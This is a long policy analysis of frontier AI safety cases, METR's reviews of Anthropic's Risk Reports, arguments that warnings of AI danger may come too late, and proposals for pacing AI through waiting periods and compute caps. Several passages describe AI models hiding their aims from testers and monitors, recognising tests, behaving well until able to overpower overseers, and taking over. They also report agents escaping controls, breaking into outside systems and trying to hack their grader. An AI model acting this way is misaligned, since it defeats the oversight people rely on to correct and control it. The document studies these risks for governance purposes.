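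Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and they are the nearest thing it has to safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Karnofsky co-wrote, was an earlier, smaller trial. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to its argument. A large part of the report concerns *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

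Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be good at acting in secret. It also claims that the misalignment it knows about will probably do little harm, and that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model everywhere is very unlikely. To support this, it cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, and tests of its current models. If such misalignment exists anyway, Anthropic thinks its monitoring and other controls are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

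Layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of three layers has a one in ten chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But a model that could hide its aims from testers could probably hide them from monitoring software too, and then the chance that all three fail together may be much closer to one in ten.

OpenAI is moving in the same direction. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability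 brings new and complex behaviour.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases into the company's process. OpenAI now reviews a model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before releasing it to the public. It keeps models in isolated environments during research and monitors them closely once staff start to use them. These steps close a gap in rules that apply only at release, since a model can do damage inside the company that built it.

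At both companies, the people who decide whether an argument is good enough also run the business. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on its Risk Reports. The board and an outside trust must also approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as risky. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

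### What METR found in Anthropic's argument

In October 2026, METR externally reviewed Anthropic's reasoning for concluding that, as of July, the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, mainly because they judged the models not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give its models good aims.

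METR's reviewers also found that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. The review was fairly light, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

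METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, since the argument that a model is safe because it is weak becomes less convincing with each new model. Anthropic expects this, and says that early safety arguments may rely heavily on what models cannot do, with later ones relying more on monitoring and evidence about models' aims. METR's review suggests that in the summer of 2026, monitoring and evidence about aims were not yet good enough to replace the argument from weakness.

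METR had come to a similar view in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought too small and too coarse to show much. In one place Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

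In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is hard to settle because of how Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research. A model can cross it by fully replacing the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or by contributing to a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR's estimate for October ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, so the pace may or may not have doubled. Anthropic would also have to judge how much of any increase came from automation and how much from extra staff or computing power.

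Some of the people best placed to check safety cases think it is too early to do so. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that most of AI companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence first, so that scientists can draw their own conclusions and work towards common standards. That will be difficult where the evidence is commercially valuable. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company said it had made redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster.

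The Risk Reports have at least made some problems public. In August, Anthropic disclosed one instance of AI agents having access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights this among several admissions.

### Can a safety case stop a company in time?

Some people propose using safety cases to control the pace of AI development. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a model was safe before deploying it, and halt development if it could not. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares this to driving towards a cliff with a plan to brake near the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is.

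To set aside the weakness of the tests, Westover imagines a magic box that can tell whether releasing a model would do direct harm. Relying on the box alone would still be a mistake. Someone could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for making it, from a company that never released it. Other companies and governments would have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, and when the time came they might have too little warning to negotiate a wider halt. Companies would also have a reason to avoid public releases and difficult tests, leaving everyone else less aware of what AI could do.

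Nobody has such a box, and Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects them to yield to that pressure, so that companies carry on as before with the auditors' approval. METR's October review lends Westover's argument some support, because its best evidence that the models were safe was their limited capability. Westover would rather slow AI research immediately, for example by banning companies from using models less than six months old in that research, and develop better ways to assess risk in the meantime.

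Defenders of safety cases can answer part of this by asking for them earlier. OpenAI wants safety documents before training continues, well before release. Anthropic recommends that arguments for its most advanced models cover theft of the weights and misuse by employees, so a company with poor security would fail to make its case. These measures address theft of a model better than theft of research methods, which a spy could take before the model existed.

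They also have a good reply to the claim that nobody can show a dangerous model to be safe. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so if no convincing argument exists, the auditors should refuse approval and the company should stop. On this view, the lack of a way to show safety makes the rule stricter, and the main danger is that auditors will approve weak arguments. Governments and companies can reduce that danger by giving auditors independence and legal power. OpenAI has made a start. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside groups, including METR, are assessing its work from inside the company, with rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

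But an auditor's instructions would have to define failure clearly. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions in all three reviews while finding serious faults in its evidence or its use of thresholds. An auditor told to judge the level of risk might have approved all three reports, while one told to judge the argument would have rejected at least the February report, and probably the August case on misalignment. Only the stricter instruction puts the burden of proof on the company, but it would have stopped development when METR thought the actual risk was low. Westover lists overlong pauses, which delay the benefits of AI and could let an adversary get ahead, among the lesser drawbacks.

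Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that releasing imperfect safety practices early and revising them repeatedly, as companies do with products, may be the best hope of reducing risk quickly enough. Companies found their biology tests ambiguous when they tried to use them. But he had also warned that if-then commitments might not be mature enough to contain extremely dangerous abilities if these arrived within a few years.

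The remaining issue is how long a company takes to respond. OpenAI can now cut off the output of a training job within 35 seconds of an order to halt, so the slow parts are deciding to give the order and then building any missing safeguard. Limiting how fast capability grows would help with both. In the table above, a company that faces a six-month wait when capability doubles every three months faces no wait when it doubles every six months. Westover's proposed limit could therefore work together with a strict safety case by giving auditors and engineers time to do their jobs.

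## The case that gradual responses will come too late

In Westover's analogy, the driver sees the edge of the cliff but brakes too late. Other critics of gradual responses expect that people will still be arguing about where the danger begins when it is already too late to respond. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. AI may go from matching the best human researchers to far surpassing everyone within months.
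2. Before those months begin, people may not see the danger, or may not agree about it.
3. If people lose control of AI during that time, they may never regain it.
4. Strong countermeasures take longer than a few months to agree on and put in force.
5. Strong countermeasures must therefore come before the evidence that would normally justify them.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If progress takes decades, for example, governments can watch and respond, and if mistakes are reversible, people can learn from a disaster as they do from plane crashes. If each premise had a 50% chance of being true, independent of the others, the chance that all four are true would be about 6%. The real figure is probably higher, because a faster takeoff also makes it more likely that people will miss the danger and that laws will be passed too late. Supporters add that even a 6% chance of permanently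 losing control would be alarming.

### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is the best-known defence of the second premise. It begins with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported it, but someone reported it in only 38% of the groups of three. Yudkowsky's explanation was that each student saw the others looking calm and did not want to seem foolish. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though many alarms are false, because everyone hears it and knows that it is acceptable to leave.

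He argued that nothing would play this role for general AI, which could do most intellectual work as well as people. Experts could not be relied on to raise the alarm, since even inventors misjudge their own progress. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes his conclusion that without an alarm people would, at best, "not act until it's too late to help much".

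Part of this is now out of date. Governments began to respond in 2023, when AI had done little damage, and people no longer seem embarrassed to be worried. Gowers (2026) reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced immediately after receiving a Fields Medal that he was leaving research for AI safety. Milmo (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* that the official who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports resigned and called the company's culture "broken".

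The view of takeoff behind the essay is also out of date. In debates with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, Yudkowsky thought that a single project, possibly a small team, might find the right design, and that its AI could then improve itself within hours or weeks. The world would have had almost nothing to observe beforehand. Instead, several very large companies have released a long series of models, which outsiders test. Most people who now fear a fast takeoff talk about one that lasts months.

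The argument can still hold after both changes. A parliament that needs two years to pass a law will be too late whether takeoff lasts twelve days or twelve months. But the longer period helps a company or a president who can act within weeks, so the argument's strength depends on who has to respond.

Alarm has also not produced agreement. Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new safety institute because he does not know how worried he should be. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan, which suggests that people can agree to prepare without agreeing on the odds.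 AI's uneven abilities may prolong the disagreement. In its position statement, *The Problem*, MIRI predicts that weak AI systems will combine subhuman and superhuman skills, so that observers can point to either failures or successes.

People outside the companies may also learn of a danger late. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review published a year after Yudkowsky and Soares's book of the same name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe how AI agents began to escape their controls inside OpenAI in May 2026 and broke into other companies' systems in July. OpenAI disclosed the problem at the end of July, and the public learned in August that it was worse than the company had first implied. A delay of that length would use up about a fifth of a year-long takeoff.

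The same episode was a warning of a kind that Yudkowsky's older picture did not allow for. The campaigner Andrea Miotti draws the opposite lesson from such warnings in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), which calls on governments to ban *superintelligence* (AI far better than people at almost everything) instead of waiting for another *warning shot*, an incident that does limited harm but reveals a much larger danger.

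### Why lessons from weaker systems may not carry over

Even a long record of testing may not resolve the worry about late evidence. Suppose that an AI system has goals its developers did not intend. As long as people can easily shut it down or retrain it, the system has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. It loses that reason once it can overpower its overseers. All the test results come from before that point, so they may not show how the system will behave afterward.

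Testers may then learn little from a good result. Suppose they think there is an even chance that a model has bad aims, and that a model with good aims passes a test 99% of the time. If a model with bad aims is reckless and passes only 10% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of bad aims to about 9%. If it is cautious and passes 98% of the time, the chance after a pass is still almost 50%.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees this as a problem of generalisation. Developers can safely test a model only where it has no real chance of seizing power, and its good behaviour must then carry over, on the first attempt, to situations where it does have that chance. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) says developers might manage this if they could rule out faked good behaviour in the safe tests and learn in depth how models generalise.

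A model's good behaviour can fail to generalise to a new skill without any deceit. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, gave Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast an example from DeepMind in June 2026. In about 2022, his team had a model called Sparrow that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After they trained it to write poetry as well, it still answered questions politely, but it would readily write horrible poems about racism.

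The team could see the poems and change the training. Irving expects a "phase shift" when models become more capable than the people supervising them, and the companies have no data from after that shift. The companies plan to train models to have good character, have models help supervise themselves, and monitor them closely. Irving thinks this could work, but knows of no strong argument that it will. He also points out that when an attempt to make a model more capable fails, the result is a weak model and the developers try again. They may not get a second attempt after a serious failure of *alignment*, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend.

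However, systems will probably not go from helpless to unbeatable in one step. Along the way they will have smaller opportunities, such as escaping a test environment or copying a password, and a model with bad aims may take one and be caught. Testers can also create fake opportunities to see whether the model takes them. These methods work well on impatient models, but a patient one that recognises tests could pass up every small opportunity, and Anthropic already admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it knows. Tests of weaker systems can therefore reveal many problems, but they are much worse at showing that no problems remain.

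### Irving's case for acting without agreement

Irving (2026) took the argument to a wider public in an October essay in TIME, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. He put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and wrote that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. The figure is a rough one, reflecting several basic disputes about AI that he expects to remain open until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants to pause AI development now rather than wait for researchers to settle them.

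Irving thinks an AI system would need only four skills to kill everyone, according to a summary of his essay in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). It would need to hack, so that it could take over computers and move between them, and to persuade people to act for it. It would also need to hide its thoughts, which Irving says the latest models do increasingly often, and to plan and coordinate with other AI agents. These skills are close to ones that companies deliberately train for, because a good programming agent also has to understand computer systems and plan long projects.

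Irving's figure of 50% is weaker than the reasoning around it. Someone who faces the same open disputes could as easily arrive at 10%, and Irving offers no calculation that would rule this out. But his case for a pause requires only that the risk is substantial and that the disputes will not be settled before it is too late to act.

The second condition is partly open to question, because new evidence can still change minds. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many forecasters revised their dates within two weeks after METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That evidence was about speed, and the dispute over alignment looks harder to settle. In an August debate that gustaf (2026) transcribed in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close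 to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yet both men want AI development to slow down or stop, so people can agree on that without first settling how hard alignment is.

### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano was for years the best-known defender of the view that AI takeoff would be gradual, and he argued against Yudkowsky's view that it would be sudden. He helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, later led AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. He told Patel (2026), in an interview titled *Paul Christiano* that he gave as a private citizen, that AI now posed a severe risk within the next 6 to 12 months. The table gives his estimates from the interview and a three-year figure reported in EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). A takeover here means that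 AI systems seize power from humanity.

| Event | Assumption about AI developers | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within a year | They do not slow down | About 1 in 3 |
| Takeover within a year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Takeover within a year | They go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |
| Takeover within three years | They take no proactive steps | Near 50% |

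If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, then at full speed, a one in three chance of superintelligence and a more than 10% chance of takeover imply that superintelligence would take over more than 30% of the time once built. Christiano's alarm therefore depends on low confidence in alignment as well as on short forecasts. He expects better training methods to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

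Paul Christiano's forecast requires only that AI keep speeding up AI research, not a sudden breakthrough. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the dates, this is close to what Christiano might have described in 2016. Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in a revised filing for its planned share sale, saying it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #193*).

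In the scenario Christiano describes, a group of AI agents inside a company gains control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies then take over the computer systems society depends on and finally overthrow the US government. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) compares the scenario's opening to a much larger version of the summer's incident at OpenAI.

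Under most plans based on capability thresholds, a company would continue until its tests showed danger, and then stop. Christiano thinks stopping at that point would have serious drawbacks. Like Westover, he fears that someone would steal the system or the methods behind it, because the leading companies' security is too weak. In Patel's summary, the likely thief is China. The company would then be under great pressure to start again, because its rival would have the same system and no intention of waiting. Christiano also doubts that companies' methods of assessing risk are mature enough to show when things are going wrong, or that managers would respond properly if they were.

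He therefore argues that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. "I think they should stop that right now," he said in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). An early pause would leave less for a thief to take and give companies time to improve their security and tests before they depend on them.

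This plan is more specific than most calls for a pause because it sets a condition for starting again. The condition may be hard to meet, and if it requires RAND's strictest level of security, which RAND thought out of reach, the pause could last for years. Irving is more hopeful about a late pause. He told Reed that governments should pursue defences they can build alone, a last-minute pause of at least a few months before someone trains a very dangerous model, and a longer international slowdown. If Christiano is right about security, the last-minute pause is the most likely of the three to fail.

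### Objections and replies

Critics can complain that nothing would ever count against this argument. Its supporters can take bad behaviour by AI systems as evidence of danger, and good behaviour as a sign that the systems may be waiting for their chance. A lack of warning fits the argument too, since supporters expect little warning. In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed getting round this by watching for "canaries", achievements that would show that human-level AI was getting close. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that canaries help only if they leave enough time to respond.

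Supporters can reply that their forecasts about speed are testable. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Christiano's one-in-three forecast can be checked that November. But one year without superintelligence would prove little. Someone who began undecided between Christiano's forecast and a sceptic's 5% would, after a year of full-speed development without superintelligence, still give Christiano's about a 41% chance of being the better one. The complaint about testability has more force against claims about hidden aims, where good behaviour may be almost worthless as evidence. Supporters should tell critics what evidence would make them less worried. Carlsmith's conditions are a start, and an outside expert could check whether Christiano's security requirement had been met.

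Early measures may also target the wrong danger. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) worries much less about rogue superintelligence than about cheap AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure. Duncan also warns that a handful of companies are using the fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) likewise separates AI safety from AI doom, so someone can reject predictions of extinction and still want safe products.

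Some early measures would serve both sides. Better-protected infrastructure, for example, would be harder for criminals or a rogue AI to take over, and hacking is first on Irving's list of dangerous skills. Duncan's point about power is harder to answer. A licence that only the largest companies could obtain would strengthen the firms whose work causes the most alarm. Christiano's proposal would avoid some of this problem by restricting the leading companies themselves, but a broad ban on powerful AI outside a few approved laboratories would not.

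Repeated warnings can also damage a forecaster's credibility. Even if Christiano's figures are right, the most likely outcome over the next year is that no takeover happens. A forecaster who correctly warned of a 10% risk each year for three years would have a 73% chance of seeing nothing happen, and many people would conclude that the forecaster had been wrong. A successful pause would also look like a false alarm. Patel subtitled the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Voters who do not know why a pause exists may soon want it to end.

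Forecasters can limit the damage by giving probabilities and stating in advance what they expect to see. They can also match their requests to what each audience will accept. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks that avoiding catastrophe may well require a pause or drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He would press AI companies and the state of California for one immediately, but would lobby Congress and the White House for one only if an incident about ten times as severe as the summer's occurs in the next six months. He expects a few companies and one state to act on a forecast, but does not count on the federal government to act before a disaster.

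## The case for slowing AI so that safeguards can keep up

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for the means to slow the development of the most advanced models. According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

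In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs wrote that society might need more time to deal with new risks, but that nobody yet had the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the letter did not call for an immediate change of pace.

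Some signers wanted more than that. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that companies had to coordinate to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, who usually supports acceleration, said the industry might have to pace development so that society had time "to harden". OpenAI's AI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

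The prisoner's dilemma in the headline explains why the companies turned to the government. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down rather than race. But each gains by racing whatever its rivals do, so they all race. A promise to slow down helps only if rivals make the same promise and each can check that the others keep it.

Companies could try to agree among themselves to slow down. In September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged them to do so in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). But US competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and an article in Lawfare argued that uncertainty about the law already discourages companies from working together on safety. The article quoted one leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Besides its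 rivals' agreement, such a company may also need the government's permission.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI should be slowed because it had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The industry calls this *recursive self-improvement*, and Amodei feared that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

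His second reason was the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei thought that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he wanted every company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

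Amodei wants to use the extra time for alignment research. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Researchers can now study today's models to learn both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. In his view, one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

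He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that the team could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

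In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they began training it and again when they began using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would have to test the model. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI, and would provide for pacing the frontier as a whole.

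The federal law would be a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as adding that a company should still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness, even if it obeyed the law.

Amodei still rejects a halt. He considers it infeasible, and also undesirable because he believes that AI will bring great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that people can build it safely. Anthropic has meanwhile taken some steps on its own. It has begun to work with embedded evaluators, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It is also delaying the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks between November and January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts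 of data.

### Making new models wait

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Researchers could still use older models during that time. A ban on all use of AI in AI research would forbid much that is harmless, because companies have used AI for years for small jobs such as filtering training data.

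It slows the feedback loop most when the loop is running fast. The table compares the best model that researchers are allowed to use with the best one their company has. It uses the simple capability index from the start of this report and assumes that each model's score follows a steady trend.

| Wait before use in AI research | Index doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
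| 14 days | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 90 days | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 9 months | 59% | 35% | 13% |

A 90-day wait barely holds researchers back when progress is slow, but when the index doubles every three months, it leaves them with a model half as capable on the index as the best one. The restriction therefore tightens as AI speeds up, without anyone having to agree that a danger has arrived. The nine-month row reflects an earlier proposal in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which notes that a long wait would also delay the moment when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its own aims.

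A wait also gives testers time. One of METR's evaluations takes at least one to two weeks, so Anthropic's 14-day wait leaves almost no time to act on a worrying result before the model starts work on its successor. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow time for a second round of tests and debate about the results.

Companies could get around the rule by improving their models in small steps. Amodei's waiting period applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone has to decide what counts as significant. A company that made ten small upgrades might never trigger a waiting period, even if the tenth version was far better than the first. An agency could prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait.

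### Limiting the computing power for research

AI companies divide their computing power between serving customers and making better models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, give an example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for research to make AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. They propose capping such research at 15%. The company could use the rest to serve more customers, do safety research, or run classifiers that detect misuse.

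Capping the computing power a company can use for AI research and training would slow progress because researchers need computing power to try out ideas, generate training data and train new models. The cap would work whether people or AI systems came up with the ideas. It would be easier to accept than a ban on training because the company would keep using its chips and could earn more from its existing models.

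But a cap on the share becomes looser as companies buy more chips. If the company in the example had about 4.3 times as much computing power, 15% of it would equal the amount it now uses for capability research. A lasting cap would have to fall over time or set an absolute limit.

The cap also requires someone to decide what counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean would include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but they admit that many cases are hard to classify. In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a way around part of the problem. A company would have to devote, say, 70% of its computing power to customers and 25% to safety work, and publish almost all the code and results from the safety work. Auditors would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used its safety computing power to make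 better models would be giving its discoveries to its rivals.

### Checking how companies use their chips

Larsen and Dean want companies to publish how they divide their computing power, with independent auditors to check the figures. They call this three-stage proposal *verified compute allocation disclosure*.

The company first records every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it, on which kind of chip and for how long. For research jobs, it also records details such as the model and the data. People and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and estimate how much of the equipment was idle. Finally, the company publishes the share of computing that went to each category.

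An auditor has to watch for mislabelled jobs and for forbidden work on chips that a company has not disclosed. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that hidden chips would defeat almost any form of pacing. A company could observe a waiting period in every data centre on its list and ignore it in one that it had left off. It could also do research with a restricted model through its public service, or with another company's model. The auditor therefore needs a complete list of the chips as well as an account of what they are doing.

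That system is demanding, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any particular detail. Its practical advantage is that companies can start before anyone passes a law or agrees on a limit. A company that has published verified figures for several months can later show that it has slowed down.

### Power to stop a model

Amodei had already argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November proposal covers training and internal use as well as commercial release. A block would have to follow a set administrative process, so officials could not make arbitrary decisions in secret.

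Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls a waiting period or a cap *unconditional pacing*, because it applies whatever anyone thinks of a particular model. A blocking power is *conditional*, since it slows nothing until an official decides that a risk is unacceptable. Officials would face the same weak evidence that makes it hard to use safety cases to pace AI. Lifland thinks they cannot avoid disputed judgements, but still prefers that the government make them, because a company deciding about its own model also considers its profits.

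Amodei hopes to control the pace of frontier AI development mainly by blocking models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland puts more trust in compute caps. Their disagreement depends on how reliable the tests of these models are. If the tests were reliable, blocks would affect only dangerous models and would burden society less than a general slowdown. But METR could not establish an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, and an official with no better evidence would have to guess whether to block it.

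### How much time would these measures buy?

Members of the AI Futures Project used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of several proposals, and the table gives their figures. Full automation of AI research here means that AI matches the best human researchers and can do all of their work.

| Measure | Assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Companies keep to it throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |
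| 60- to 90-day wait | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all office work |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | It starts in January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

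The estimates for the two waits and the training delay are medians, and Lifland reports high uncertainty about the 60- to 90-day wait. The estimate for that wait assumes that it covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption, so a rule with Amodei's narrower wording would probably gain less time. The figure for the cap is a rough estimate.

The training delay has so little effect because it postpones only one step. While the company waits, its researchers keep finding better methods, which it can use when training starts. Lifland calls the stock of unused methods a *software overhang*. Like a stock of unused chips, it could lead to a sudden burst of progress once training resumed, and a spy could steal it in the meantime. Lifland suspects that the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but even a delay several times longer than the estimate would be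 short.

All the figures come from people who want a slowdown and expect AI to automate AI research soon. That expectation matters most for the waiting periods, because making companies use older models will hardly slow them if AI contributes little to research. But progress would then be slower anyway, so the extra time would be less urgent.

Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research, but the waiting period he proposes would add about two months before AI fully automated AI research. A fast-moving legislature might need two years, twelve times as long, to pass a major law. Blocking dangerous models could add more time, but nobody can say how much, because that depends on how long companies take to make the models safe. Of the measures in the table, only the cap comes close to Amodei's target, and Larsen and Dean think even a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI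 takeover. They would use the year to put a longer-lasting regime in place.

### Would a slower America lose to China?

Opponents of pacing in the United States often say that China would catch up. Writing for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is computing power. American companies lead by only a few months in research, but the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, a lead that would take years to close.

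A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. The speedup is smaller than the computing advantage because experiments often have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much of its lead an American company would lose under the 15% cap. Suppose a Chinese company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, while the American company obeys the cap. The American company would have about 82% as much computing power for research as its rival. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, its research would be about 9% slower, and it would lose a little over a month of its lead each year. A complete halt would lose it twelve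 months each year, so a lead of a few months could last through a year of the cap but not a year-long halt.

Parrack also thinks pacing might slow AI development less than it appears to. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have prevented some of these delays. A slowdown would also give companies time to protect their secrets from spies. Lifland and colleagues add that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods, so they would have less to copy if the best American models improved more slowly.

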